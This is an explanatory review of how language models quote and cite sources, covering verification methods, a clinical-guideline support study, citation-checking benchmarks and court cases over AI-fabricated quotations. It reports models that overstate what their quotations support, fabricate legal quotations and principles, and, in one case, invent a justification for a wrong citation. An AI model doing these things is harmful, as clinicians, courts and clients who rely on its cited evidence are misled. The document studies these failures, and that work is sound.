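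The classifier ranked first largely because it was more selective. It displayed nothing for 60 of the 100 chunks, compared with 35 for Mistral Small with a prompt that encouraged longer extracts. With that prompt, Mistral Small found 73% of the marked words, so a lawyer who must not miss a clause might reasonably prefer it despite its F1 of 46.6.

The classifier's lead of five points is also uncertain. The 100 pairs come from only 20 questions, and the researchers chose the classifier's threshold by its score on those same pairs. The comparison included none of the leading closed models. Still, the classifier is far smaller than the models it was compared with and takes about half a second per chunk on an ordinary processor.

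The classifier displayed only 36% of the marked passages in full, so badly placed cuts are a risk. The software joins stretches that are no more than 20 characters apart and includes the words between them, so it would restore a "not" skipped mid-sentence. It could not restore the "not" if the extract began just after it, with "take both drugs".

### Training a model to quote from memory

*Verifiable by Design* (Zhang, Marone and colleagues, 2024) introduces Quote-Tuning, which trains a model to repeat more text from Wikipedia. The model writes several answers to each of 20,000 prompts. Software scores each answer by the share of its 25-character runs that occur in Wikipedia, a form of n-gram overlap, then pairs a high-scoring answer with a lower-scoring one of similar length. Further training on these pairs makes the model favour the higher-scoring answers.

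Training raised Llama 2 7B's average score from 25.7% to 59.2% when it continued the openings of Wikipedia passages. On factual questions, the chat version's score rose from 34.9% to 54.5%. Generating 32 answers and keeping the one with the most overlap achieved much of this gain without training, scoring 47.9% on the Wikipedia passages and 50.4% on the questions, but it takes much more computation to run.

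This model has no source document in its context window, and it doesn't mark which words are quotations or name the article they come from. A run of 25 characters is only about four or five words, so an answer can score well by joining phrases from unrelated pages. Zhang, Marone and colleagues acknowledge that their score does not favour a few long quotations over many short ones. The guideline sentence without "not" would still score about 79% if the original were in the collection. A model also can't reproduce from memory a private contract or a report published after its training.

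A similar reward could encourage accurate copying from a supplied document if the software compared the answer with that document instead of Wikipedia. GopherCite's penalty for misquotation was a simple version of this.

### Choosing a method

| Method | Guarantee | Main cost | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check and retry | Displayed quotations pass the matching rule | Extra model calls for failures | An irrelevant replacement, or a claim left without evidence |
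| Pointer citation | Inserted words are at the named location | Splitting and numbering the source | The wrong location, or no citation |
| Constrained decoding | The quotation is an unbroken run of source text | An index and control of token probabilities | A quotation that contradicts its claim or stops too soon |
| Span extraction | Every displayed word comes from the source | Training a classifier | Missed evidence and bad cuts |
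| Training to quote from memory | None | Training the model | Joined fragments with no named source |

With only a prompt, the strongest models now pass nearly every check on short quotations from clean text, so constrained decoding would improve their wording very little. Checking is still worthwhile because it takes little compute, and because even a very low failure rate produces many errors in a large job. Claude Opus 5's failure rate could be as high as 0.28%, which would mean about 15,000 failures among 5.4 million quotations, the size of Wang's job.

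Constrained decoding and span extraction make more sense for small models, which some organisations run on their own computers to keep documents private or save money. These models misquote more often, and the organisation controls the software that picks each token.

Pointers are most useful for long passages, where even a strong model has many chances to make a copying error. A pointer needs only the first and last sentence numbers, however long the passage is. For short quotations, it is probably safer for a strong model to write out the words and name their location, because a program can then compare the words with the text at that location, which it can't do with a pointer alone.

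## When an exact quotation does not support the claim

An answer can quote its source exactly and still make claims that the quotations don't support. In one example from Zhang and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 wrote that a patient should hear about taking 81 mg of aspirin a day, "started from 12 weeks' gestation", to lower her risk of preeclampsia, a pregnancy complication involving high blood pressure. The guideline passage it quoted recommends counselling about the benefits of "low-dose (81 mg/day) aspirin" in reducing that risk, but gives no starting time. A clinician has to look for the starting time elsewhere in the guideline or trust the model.

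A quotation supports a claim if the quoted words alone establish it. String matching cannot measure this, so even GopherCite, which constrains its quotations to match the source exactly, needed human raters.

### From a claim to full support

Zhang and colleagues test every answer in stages. Software removes the citations and splits the remaining text into sentences, and a model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, picks out the sentences that make a checkable clinical claim. The software then tests whether each claim has a citation and whether at least one of its quotations passes the verbatim check. For claims that pass, DeepSeek V4 Flash receives only the question, the claim and the quotations that passed, and judges whether the quotations support every point of the claim, some points or none, or contradict it.

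The table shows the percentage of each model's claims that remain after each test.

| Model | Claims | Citation | Verbatim quotation | At least partial support | Full support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 568 | 100.0 | 99.1 | 98.9 | 78.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 536 | 99.8 | 98.3 | 98.3 | 75.6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 612 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 73.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 658 | 98.0 | 98.0 | 97.7 | 37.1 |
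| Claude Sonnet 5 | 657 | 95.0 | 94.5 | 93.6 | 36.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 661 | 98.5 | 97.9 | 97.3 | 33.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 345 | 74.8 | 56.5 | 47.0 | 24.9 |

Claude Opus 5 made 658 claims and gave a verbatim quotation for 645 of them. The quotations fully supported only 244 of those 645 claims, though just two claims had no support at all. GPT-5.4 misquoted more often, but its quotations fully supported about twice as large a share of its claims. Among the stronger models, accurate quotation is therefore a poor guide to whether the quoted text supports the claim.

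Claude Opus 5 scored somewhat higher in two repeat runs, at 43.4% and 43.2%. It averaged 41.2% over the three runs, compared with 78.4% for GPT-5.4, so the gap is not due to one unusual run.

### Four kinds of shortfall

Zhang and colleagues sort the claims without full support into four kinds. The table gives the number of each.

| Kind | What the claim does | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.4 | All fourteen models |
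|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported addition | Adds a point that the quotation doesn't address | 347 | 98 | 2,725 |
| Strength inflation | Turns "may consider" into "should", or drops a hedge | 40 | 14 | 293 |
| Scope inflation | Extends a recommendation for one group to a wider one | 9 | 9 | 115 |
| Causal upgrade | Presents an association as a cause | 5 | 1 | 12 |

The aspirin claim is an unsupported addition, as are about 87% of all the shortfalls. A longer or second quotation can often fix an addition. The other three claims are overstatements, which another quotation can fix only if the guideline makes the stronger statement elsewhere. If it doesn't, the model has to change the claim.

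Long claims contain more points to support, and Claude Opus 5 writes many long claims. The next table shows the percentage of claims with a verbatim quotation that are fully supported.

| Length of claim | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Under 25 words | 59.3 | 81.0 |
| 25–34 words | 42.6 | 76.4 |
| 35 words or more | 28.1 | 72.1 |
| All lengths | 37.8 | 76.9 |

If Claude Opus 5 had written claims of the same lengths as GPT-5.4's and kept its own rate in each row, its overall rate would have been about 44.5%. Claim length therefore accounts for at most seven of the 39 percentage points between the two models.

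Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash quoted nearly the same amount of text verbatim, about 118 and 119 characters for every 100 characters of claim, so the amount doesn't explain the rest of the gap between them. Gemini's quotations fully supported 73.5% of its claims, which evidently stay closer to the quoted passages than Opus's do.

### How reliable the verdicts are

Since a model judged support, two of the study's authors labelled 70 claims and their quotations without seeing its verdicts. They agreed with the judge on 91.4% and 88.6% of the cases, and with each other on 91.4%. Cohen's kappa corrects such figures for chance:

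κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The judge agreed with each person (0.858 and 0.810) about as well as the two people agreed with each other (0.853).

In most of the disagreements, the judge was stricter than the people. Both people agreed with the judge on all 30 claims it had rated fully supported. Of the 30 it had rated partially supported, one person rated four as fully supported and the other rated five. If people would upgrade 15% of all partial verdicts, Claude Opus 5's share of full support would rise from 37.1% to about 46% and GPT-5.4's from 75.6% to about 79%. This rough estimate from a small sample suggests that the published figures are slightly too low, particularly for models with many partial verdicts.

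The share of claims judged fully supported also depends on the judge. With Grok 4.3 as judge, 29.6% of Claude Opus 5's claims with verbatim quotations were fully supported, compared with 64.1% of GPT-5.4's. With GPT-5 mini as judge, the figures were 38.9% and 76.3%, close to the original judge's. All three judges rated Claude Opus 5's claims fully supported far less often than GPT-5.4's.

### Evidence that the model read but did not quote

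A critic could object that this standard is too strict. If the guideline gives the starting date for aspirin in the sentence after the quotation, the date isn't fabricated, and a reader can confirm it by opening the section.

Zhang and colleagues tested how often the missing evidence was available. For each partly supported claim with an unsupported addition, DeepSeek V4 Flash searched the sections that the answering model had read and copied out any passage that supplied the missing point. Software checked that the passage was verbatim. The search succeeded for 316 of 345 such claims by Claude Opus 5. If these passages are counted as support, the share of fully supported claims rises from 37.1% to 85.1% for Claude Opus 5 and from 75.6% to 92.7% for GPT-5.4. The higher figures are less certain because the human labels covered the original verdicts but not this search.

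Of the 98 claims by Claude Opus 5 that still fell short, 13 had no verbatim quotation, 31 added something for which no evidence was recovered, and 54 were overstatements. The overstatements, about 8% of all its claims, went beyond what their quotations said on the same point, which is a more serious fault than quoting too little.

The objection is right that a test of whether a model makes things up should count the evidence in the whole section, and 37.1% would be a very misleading answer to that question. But developers attach quotations so that a busy reader doesn't have to open the section. That reader won't see the unquoted sentence, and clinicians act on details like a starting date. The stricter standard is therefore the right one for measuring what a reader can verify from the answer alone. Neither rate measures whether the advice is correct, since a guideline can itself be out of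 date.

The problem is partly due to the original prompt, which asked for short quotations. With the study's other prompt, which asked for support for every point, full support rose to 54.0% for Claude Opus 5 and 88.2% for GPT-5.4. Claude Opus 5's result was about 13 points above its three-run average. GPT-4.1 mini fell from 13.2% to 8.3%, largely because fewer of its claims had a verbatim quotation at all. A developer could also tell the model to drop any detail it cannot quote.

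### Selective quotation

Judging the quotation alone can also be too lenient. Suppose a model claims that older patients should not take both drugs, and quotes the invented guideline sentence only as far as "both drugs". The quotation is exact and establishes the whole claim, so it passes every test in the sequence. But the model has left out the exception for patients whose potassium is checked.

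In scope inflation, the claim omits a condition that the quotation contains, so the judge can compare the two. In selective quotation, the quotation omits the condition too, so the judge has no way to know that it exists. Any such cases in the guideline study count as full support. Asking for short quotations presumably makes selective quotation more common.

Detecting selective quotation requires the surrounding text. One approach would be to give a model the claim and the whole section and ask it to copy any passage that limits or contradicts the claim. A string search can then confirm that the passage appears in the section, and a person can decide whether leaving it out matters. Extending every quotation to the end of its sentence takes less work, but it misses exceptions stated elsewhere.

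### Weighting claims by possible harm

A missing dose matters more than a missing detail about how researchers ran a study, but a simple rate counts them equally. VETSCORE, the scoring method that Kartáč and colleagues developed for veterinary answers, gives more weight to claims that could do more harm. A model splits a passage of an answer into single claims and decides whether the excerpts support each one. In a separate step, it rates from 1 to 5 how much harm could follow if the claim were wrong and a vet acted on it. The score is:

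score = 1 − (sum of wᵖ for unsupported claims) / (sum of wᵖ for all claims)

Here w is the harm rating and p is 2.426. The researchers chose this exponent so that, if all five ratings were equally common, the claims rated 5 would carry half the total weight. The weights for ratings 1 to 5 are about 1, 5.4, 14.4, 28.9 and 49.6.

Suppose a passage contains two claims, one giving a drug dose for dogs (rated 5) and the other that a study enrolled 42 dogs (rated 2). If the excerpts support only the second, counting the claims equally gives 0.50, but VETSCORE gives 5.4/(49.6 + 5.4), or about 0.10. If they support only the dose, VETSCORE gives about 0.90.

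A claim's rating can depend on the claims around it. In one example from the rating instructions, the highest dose tested in a study is rated 1 when it appears alone, but 4 when it appears beside a claim that no dose caused adverse effects, because a vet could read the two together as a safe limit.

If a passage contains only one claim and the excerpts don't support it, dividing by the total weight cancels out the claim's weight, so the score is 0 whether the claim is a dose or a sample size. The researchers therefore also report an absolute penalty, which is the sum of the unsupported claims' weights, not divided by the total. For the two claims above, considered separately, the penalties are 49.6 and 5.4.

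The researchers compared the method with harm-weighted scores calculated from the labels of 18 veterinary students and professionals. With Gemini 3.6 Flash as the judge, the weights raised the correlation for the absolute penalty from 0.666 to 0.740 but lowered it for the divided score within each passage from 0.770 to 0.760. The experts agreed less about harm than about support, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.462 for harm and 0.623 for support (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Unsupported claims shouldn't all count equally, but the weights seem more useful for deciding which ones a person should check first than for ranking whole answers.

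### The right topic but the wrong passage

A model can also give a correct answer and cite the wrong part of the document. *CiteVQA* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 1,897 questions about 711 PDFs, which averaged about 41 pages. The models saw images of the pages and, with each answer, had to give the coordinates of boxes around the paragraphs, tables or figures that supported it. An answer earned strict credit only if a judging model rated it at least 4 out of 5 for correctness. The judge also had to rate the evidence at least 4 out of 5 for relevance, or the boxes had to match at least 60% of the crucial items.

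GPT-5.4 averaged 87.1 out of 100 for correctness but earned strict credit on only 59.0% of questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro earned strict credit most often, on 76.0% of questions, and averaged 86.1 for correctness. The best open model, Qwen3-VL-235B, averaged 72.3 for correctness and earned strict credit on 22.5% of questions. In the models that Ma and colleagues analysed, citing the wrong page or the wrong item caused 35–52% of the failures, badly drawn boxes around the right item caused only 1–5%, and wrong answers caused the rest.

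Coordinates are an awkward way to cite evidence, however. In *Evidence Attribution in Visual Document Understanding without Coordinates or Region Labels*, Liu, Zhang and Xiao (2026) had six open models copy the supporting words instead, then used software to find the matching region of the page. The share of correct answers with inadequate evidence fell from 82–97% to 39–65%. Much of the failure therefore came from the output format, but a large part remained when the models quoted. The software returns a region for every quotation, so a fabricated quotation can point to a real and plausible part of the page. A string search before this step would expose most fabricated quotations.

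Models have similar trouble when they check citations. *Is this Citation on Point?* used about 2,000 citations from American court opinions and 750 from legal briefs. The models received the text of the cited page and had to decide whether it supported the statement. In the hardest version, the researcher changed only the page number, so the citation named the right case but usually led to a passage on a different point. The models wrongly accepted 39–63% of these citations for court opinions and 17–48% for briefs. When the citation named an unrelated case, they accepted at most 7%.

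In one example, a court opinion quotes an earlier case on the rule that "statements must be analyzed in context". The altered citation leads to a page about competition between casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation and wrote that the page "explicitly says" something about context, which it does not. About two-thirds of the GPT-5 errors the researcher examined included a similar invented justification. A reviewer who reads only the model's explanation would find it convincing.

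Some of the altered pages may have supported the statement by chance, since legal analysts agreed with the test's labels in only 84–88% of cases. The models also differ in how readily they flag a citation. Claude Opus 4.6 missed more wrong pages in court opinions than any other model but flagged only 4.1% of valid citations, whereas GPT-4o missed the fewest and flagged 34.9%. GPT-5's detection rate rose from 55.5% to 68.8% when the prompt told it to check the cited page for the quoted words and the specific point, but its false alarm rate also rose, from 11.6% to 16.9%.

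These results seem to conflict with the guideline study, where the judge agreed with people about 90% of the time. The tasks differ in several ways, but one likely reason is that the guideline judge read a sentence or two, while the legal models read a whole page on a related subject. If so, support is easier to judge from a short exact quotation, provided software has already confirmed that the quotation is in the source.

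### How citations affect readers' trust

Kartáč and colleagues warn that citations can make people less critical of an answer, and cite two experiments. In one, *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people each asked a chatbot ten questions and rated their trust in the replies. The replies had zero, one or five citations. Some participants saw citations to relevant web pages, and others saw citations to pages chosen at random from earlier participants' questions. Citations raised trust even when they were random, though relevant ones raised it more. Five citations had no more effect than one.

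Participants checked the citations in only 9.77% of the replies that had any. That figure probably overstates how often they read a source, because hovering over a citation was enough to reveal its address. Those who checked reported lower trust, but they may have checked because they were already suspicious.

*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) reports the second, much larger experiment, in which a representative sample of 4,927 American adults saw AI search results. Reference links increased participants' trust in the results and their willingness to share them by the same amount whether the links worked, were broken or were invented.

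Both experiments varied the citations but not the accuracy of the answers, so they don't show that citations make false answers more believable than true ones. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) tested both correct and incorrect claims made by a chatbot that analyses data. The chatbot's citations opened a window showing the steps and results behind each claim. Compared with no explanation, these citations made correct claims seem more accurate and incorrect ones less accurate.

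People may also check more when asked to. *Show me the evidence* (2026) asked participants to verify a model's answers using two readily available passages of evidence. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), 64% of the participants opened both passages for every claim, and only three people opened none.

Printing a quotation beside its claim is a good idea because it is closer to these last two designs than to a bare link. It should help readers most when the quotation is plainly about something else. They are less likely to notice when the claim adds a detail that the quotation doesn't support. For example, someone who sees the right drug, dose and purpose in a quotation about aspirin could easily miss that it doesn't include the starting date given in the claim.

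## What misquotation costs in legal review and audit

Lawyers and auditors sign their work, so they are responsible for any false quotation in it, even if a model produced it. There is better evidence of the consequences in law than in audit, because judges explain in published decisions what went wrong and who was penalized.

In common-law countries such as the United States, a higher court's decision binds the courts below it, and they apply its legal tests as worded, much as they would a statute. The test in *Masson*, for example, was whether an altered quotation made "a material change in the meaning". A lawyer who left out "material" would be telling the judge that even a trivial change in meaning meets the test.

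Lawyers therefore cite exactly where the words appear. In the citation "*Schimmel v. Levin* (2011) 195 Cal.App.4th 81, 86–87", the decision is in volume 195 of a series of law reports and starts on page 81. The final numbers, 86–87, are the pincite, the pages that contain the quoted words or the point the lawyer relies on. Without a pincite, a judge may have to search a whole decision for one sentence. Liu and colleagues, whose test of citation checkers is described earlier, mention an Ohio federal court that said it would disregard case citations without pincites.

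### Twenty-one false quotations in one brief

That citation to *Schimmel* comes from a real brief, where it accompanied two sentences about a limit on repeated requests for summary judgment, which is a ruling without a trial. The citation gives a specific page, but *Schimmel* doesn't mention summary judgment. The California Court of Appeal discussed the brief in *Noland v. Land of the Free, L.P.* (2025, available on FindLaw). The court found that 21 of the 23 case quotations in the opening brief were fabricated.

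Most of the cited cases exist, so a reviewer who only looked up the case names would have missed most of the false quotations. Searching the decisions for the quoted words would have exposed them. For example, the brief attributed the phrase "frivolous litigation tactics" to *Heckert v. MacDonald*. The court found that neither "frivolous" nor "tactics" appears in that decision, which is about a claim for legal fees against an estate agent.

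Noland's lawyer had written the first drafts himself, then used ChatGPT to "enhance" them. He ran the results through other AI platforms to check for errors and filed them without reading them again. The opposing lawyers apparently didn't notice the fabrications either until the court raised the matter.

The court ordered the lawyer to pay $10,000, give his client a copy of the opinion and certify that he had done so. It also had a copy sent to the State Bar. It could have struck out the brief or dismissed the appeal, but nothing suggested that Noland knew what her lawyer had filed, so it decided the case on its merits and ruled against her. Looking up all 23 quotations at five minutes each would have taken less than two hours.

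### Quotations that reverse the law

In *Lexos Media IP, LLC v. Overstock.com, Inc.* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas listed eleven sets of errors in a brief filed by Lexos. Eight of them included a quotation that was not in the decision cited for it. Lexos was suing over patents on changing the appearance of a cursor. Its expert witness had used only half of the agreed definition of "cursor image", and the brief responded to Overstock's request to exclude his evidence.

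These eight errors varied in seriousness. In one, the brief credited a well-known sentence about "vigorous cross-examination" to a Tenth Circuit case instead of its source, the Supreme Court case *Daubert*. The court noted that the statement of law was correct, so a judge misled by the citation would still have applied the right rule.

Another quotation could have led the judge to the wrong rule. According to the brief, the appeals court in *Liquid Dynamics* wrote that judges should not exclude expert testimony "simply because the expert applied an incorrect claim construction", meaning a wrong reading of the patent's terms. The court never wrote this, and it upheld the exclusion of expert evidence that rested on an impermissible reading. The fabricated quotation made the case appear to support Lexos on the point in dispute, although the ruling went against Lexos's position.

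The lawyer's use of ChatGPT may have encouraged these errors. For one draft, he asked it to write an order as a judge, denying the request and citing supporting case law. That prompt set the conclusion before the model had any evidence, so the model had to produce authorities that fit. He wasn't asking it to copy from judgments he had supplied, so the errors don't show how accurately models copy from a document in the context window. The same is true of most false quotations in court filings.

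Five lawyers signed the brief, but only one had used ChatGPT. Two of the others had not read it. A fourth, the local lawyer who filed it, read it but did not check the citations because none looked suspicious. The court held that all five had broken Rule 11 of the federal rules, under which a signature certifies that the lawyer has made a reasonable inquiry into the law, a duty no lawyer can delegate. The court released the most junior of the five from further sanctions and penalised the other four according to their part in the errors.

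The false material also harmed the client, Lexos. Lexos asked to file a corrected brief with new authority and extra argument, but the court allowed only a version with the false material removed. Lexos therefore had to oppose the exclusion of its technical expert with fewer authorities than it might have found by ordinary research.

### Removing the quotation marks

The easiest way to repair an exposed false quotation is to delete the quotation marks, as a lawyer did in a Delaware dispute over the payment of legal fees. Vice Chancellor Lori Will described the events in her order of 1 July 2026, *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al.* The plaintiffs filed their brief on 22 January. Five days later, the defendants pointed out fictitious citations, fabricated quotations and invented legal propositions in it. The next day, the plaintiffs' lawyer admitted using generative AI to revise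 the text and filed a correction that removed quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the law.

For example, the corrected brief still cited a 2002 case, *Perconti*, for the idea that a company's managers usually have a financial stake aligned with it. Will noted that *Perconti* contains no such idea and is about using company money for personal benefit. The lawyer also complained that the defendants should have discussed the errors with him before going to the court. Will replied that there was "nothing to negotiate or compromise" when a lawyer submits false citations.

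In *Masson*, Justice White observed that a writer who cannot remember someone's exact words can leave out the quotation marks. This works only if the paraphrase is accurate. In the Delaware brief, the source supported neither the wording nor the substance, so deleting the quotation marks turned a fabricated quotation into an unsupported claim. It also made the error harder to find, because a string search can check only words presented as a quotation.

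Will gave her decision on 13 November 2026. The court ordered the lawyer to pay $2,500 and did not penalise his firm, according to Bureau of AI's *Delaware Chancery Court fined a Richards Layton & Finger attorney $2,500* (2026). He chaired the firm's AI subcommittee and was leading its trial of Perplexity's product for businesses, according to Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (2026). He had left the citation checks to a junior lawyer and a paralegal.

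Other courts have reacted more severely to false corrections. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells American legal data, summarises an Oregon case, *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, in which lawyers deleted fake cases but kept the statements of law those cases had supposedly supported. The judge called this a coverup. A database of such cases records $110,204.38 against the lawyers' side, the largest amount in any of its American entries involving a lawyer, although it doesn't separate fines from awards of legal fees.

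A false explanation of a fabricated quotation can do more damage than the quotation itself. Brinsa also describes a federal prosecutor who filed fabricated quotations and, when the court asked about them, said he had filed a draft by mistake and did not mention that he had used AI. The Justice Department's Office of Professional Responsibility found that he had knowingly violated his duty of candour.

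### How many cases there are

Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, began the database in April 2025. It had 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Charlotin lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on false material from generative AI, plus a few in which the use of AI was only alleged, so the database doesn't include every false citation. Some entries record only a warning.

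Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, has a separate label for false quotations. Its entry for *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 case that first drew wide attention to the problem, lists ten fabricated cases, one false quotation and seven misrepresented cases. One entry can contain several kinds of error, so the total of 2,334 is not a count of false quotations. Vaquill's October 2026 analysis of the data divides the entries by party, tool and penalty but not by type of error.

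The limited evidence suggests that false quotations are common. *A Status Check on Hallucinated Case Law Incidents* (Social Science Space, 2026) reports that fabricated citations were the most common type of incident up to mid-December 2025, and that false quotations were also frequent. In February 2026, the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit wrote that the problem "now often manifests as false quotes" or as false statements of law (Calvert, *A Ceaseless Struggle*, 2026).

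The number of cases seems to be falling. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second and 376 for the third, a 19% drop from the first quarter to the third. The fourth quarter had 117 by 23 November and would reach about 200 at that rate, though some recent decisions are probably not in the database yet. Charlotin credits better models and tools, and thinks there are not that many cases, all things considered.

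Liu and colleagues, who were more pessimistic about the models, gave eight generations of ChatGPT's free default model the same 92 requests for legal documents and checked more than 8,000 of the resulting citations. About 25% of citations from the early GPT-3.5 models were false, compared with 1.23% from the best GPT-4o version of mid-2024 and 6.57% from GPT-5.1. The experiment stopped at the end of 2025, so models could have improved in 2026. The researchers counted a citation as false only if the case did not exist or had a different name. Neither that measure nor the number of court cases can show whether models now misquote real cases less often.

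The database includes only errors that somebody caught, so it can't be used to calculate the share of AI-assisted briefs that contain a false quotation. Nobody knows how many AI-assisted briefs courts receive or how many errors pass unnoticed. Errors could easily be missed, as they were in *Noland* by opposing lawyers who had every reason to look for them.

### A test of automatic citation checkers

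Liu and colleagues built LePhantomCite, a set of 1,300 test items, to measure how well AI systems catch false citations. A thousand of the items are excerpts from 245 briefs filed in federal appeals courts between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers had today's models. The researchers inserted errors into half of these excerpts. The other 300 items are statements by language models of what a case decided, and only 42 of them proved correct. In all, 1,107 of the set's 4,499 citations contain an error.

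The inserted errors are of five kinds:

- The citation leads to no real case.
- The case name and the citation belong to different cases.
- The pincite gives the wrong page.
- The quotation has one or two words replaced by near-synonyms.
- The brief misstates what the case decided.

Each model worked as an agent that could search a legal database and the web, open decisions and search within them. It had up to 30 steps for each excerpt. The median excerpt had only two citations, but GPT-5 took 15.3 steps on average. The tools raised the share of errors GPT-5 found from 58.2% to 84.4%.

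GPT-5 found 95.2% of the misquotations, 83.2% of the misstated decisions and only 52.8% of the wrong pincites. The misquotations in the test keep the original meaning, so it doesn't measure how well a model notices a missing "not" or an invented sentence.

The next table combines the results for all five kinds. Precision is the share of warnings that were right, and recall is the share of errors found. The last column, calculated from the other two, is the number of false warnings a reviewer would get in documents containing 100 errors.

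| System | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | F1 (%) | False warnings per 100 errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 76.1 | 62.8 | 68.8 | 20 |
| GPT-5 | 40.8 | 84.4 | 55.0 | 122 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 28.9 | 65.0 | 40.0 | 160 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 21.1 | 55.1 | 30.5 | 206 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.9 | 66.9 | 27.0 | 329 |
| Qwen3-8B | 12.0 | 41.1 | 18.6 | 301 |

Claude Code has the best F1, but it missed more than a third of the errors. GPT-5 found about 22 more errors in every 100 but gave about 103 more false warnings. If a reviewer needs ten minutes to dismiss each false warning, GPT-5's take about 20 hours and Claude Code's about three. GPT-5's longer list may be worth the time for a court filing, where one missed fabrication can bring a sanction. But a reviewer who finds that three in five warnings are wrong may start to skim them.

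A larger share of the warnings would be false in a careful brief, because nearly a quarter of the citations in the test contain an error, far more than a competent lawyer would file. If each warning concerns one citation, GPT-5 raises roughly 40 false warnings for every 100 correct citations, and Claude Code raises about six. In a brief with 100 citations and one error, a lawyer using GPT-5 would probably get one correct warning and about 40 false ones.

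### Why access to the text limits the check

Many false warnings arose because the models could not find a genuine case. They searched CourtListener, a free collection of American court decisions run by the nonprofit Free Law Project. The test included 132 correct citations that could not be looked up on CourtListener. Gemini 2.5 Flash treated 65.9% of them as false, and GPT-5 treated 25.0% as false. GPT-5 often searched other sources and confirmed 40 of the citations that way.

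Missing page numbers explain much of the trouble with pincites. A model can't work out by reasoning which page a sentence is on if its copy of the decision has no page breaks. Free collections lack page numbers for many decisions that have them on the commercial services Westlaw and LexisNexis. Of the decisions the agents retrieved, 19.9% had no usable text or no page numbers.

Liu and colleagues examined the false cases, mismatched names and misquotations that GPT-5 missed, and found that 36.7% of the misses happened because it reached its limit of 30 steps before checking the citation. It often wasted steps by repeating a search that had already failed. Another 30.6% came from unreliable behaviour, such as stopping early or returning its answer in the wrong format. A full brief would be much harder for it to check than a short excerpt, since the longest brief they collected has 193 pages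 and more than 1,000 citations.

Courts most often catch the people with the least access to legal databases. Hicks (2026) notes in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that most cases in Charlotin's database involve people representing themselves. Vaquill counted 885 such entries among 1,492 from the United States. Commercial providers can charge up to $100 for a search, and the federal courts' own system charges by the page. In Canada, the free service CanLII has nearly every decision since 2001, so a tribunal there could reasonably observe that a simple search would show whether a case exists.

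The agents did find more than ten mistakes that human lawyers had made in the original briefs. This suggests they could be useful as a second reader that flags doubtful citations, while a string search checks the wording.

### What the profession requires

Under professional rules, the lawyer who files a document must check it. In *Noland*, the court called it "a fundamental duty of attorneys" to read the authorities they cite. In Formal Opinion 512 (2024), the American Bar Association tells senior lawyers to set clear policies on generative AI. As Vaquill notes, the opinion makes the amount of checking depend on the tool and the task, and gives no fixed standard.

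Some courts have added their own rules. One American state amended its court rules in 2026 to require people filing documents to verify that their authorities "exist and are accurately cited", according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations*. The Fifth Circuit considered requiring a certificate about AI use but decided against it. The existing duties seem broad enough, since the lawyers in *Lexos* broke a rule that doesn't mention AI. A certificate might remind people to check, but it would add little if they signed it as carelessly as those lawyers signed their brief.

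Prompt honesty can reduce the penalty. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, the Fifth Circuit fined a lawyer $2,500 and wrote that it would probably have been more lenient if she had been more forthcoming. In June 2026 the Ninth Circuit fined two lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practice before it for six months. Vaquill quotes the Ninth Circuit as instructing lawyers who discover an error to tell the court and the other side immediately and to disclose where the error came from.

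### Reviewing a judgment the model has been given

Much legal work consists of extracting passages from supplied documents, and models can fabricate content even in this task, which ought to be safer than finding authorities. *ChatGPT Unveils Its Limits* (2025) tested ChatGPT on extracting principles of law from court judgments. From one judgment that was neither especially long nor complicated, ChatGPT produced three principles, all fabricated and on subjects unrelated to the text. From another, it produced both genuine and fabricated principles, so a reviewer who checked the first and found it correct would have been wrong to trust the rest.

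ChatGPT also presented facts and the parties' own statements as principles of law. A party's statement can be quoted verbatim from the judgment and still have no authority, and the court may even have rejected it. In other cases, ChatGPT named an earlier file as the source instead of the judgment under analysis. The test is from 2025, and newer models' much better results on clinical guidelines suggest that wholesale fabrication from a supplied text is now rarer. Newer models could still confuse a party's argument with the court's ruling, even when they quote it accurately.

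### Why auditors need traceable evidence

Investors and lenders rely on an auditor's opinion without seeing the evidence, so other people must be able to retrace the work. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) requires records that would let an experienced auditor with no connection to the job understand the procedures, evidence and conclusions. British auditors work under a similar standard, ISA (UK) 230, issued by the Financial Reporting Council. These general duties apply equally to evidence that a model has extracted.

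Suppose a company's loan agreement requires its earnings to stay at or above 1.25 times its interest payments. The ratio is 1.22, so the company is in breach, and the lender may be able to demand immediate repayment. An earlier version of the agreement set the minimum at 1.20. If a model quotes that version, the auditor will record that the company has met the requirement, and the accounts may show the debt as due years later than the lender could demand it.

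That quotation would pass a string search of the whole audit file, because the words are genuine. The search must cover only the current agreement, and someone has to establish which one that is. A converted file creates a further risk. The PCAOB's standard on audit evidence treats original documents as more reliable than digitised copies, whose reliability depends on the controls over the conversion. The auditor should check a figure like 1.25 against the original page.

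Consulting reports raise similar problems, although most are not formal audits. In 2025 Deloitte Australia reviewed a government system for penalising jobseekers who miss their obligations, under a contract worth about A$440,000. Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited works that did not exist and attributed to a federal judge a quotation the judge had never written. In October 2025 the Associated Press reported that Deloitte had issued a corrected version without the quotation and would repay part of its fee.

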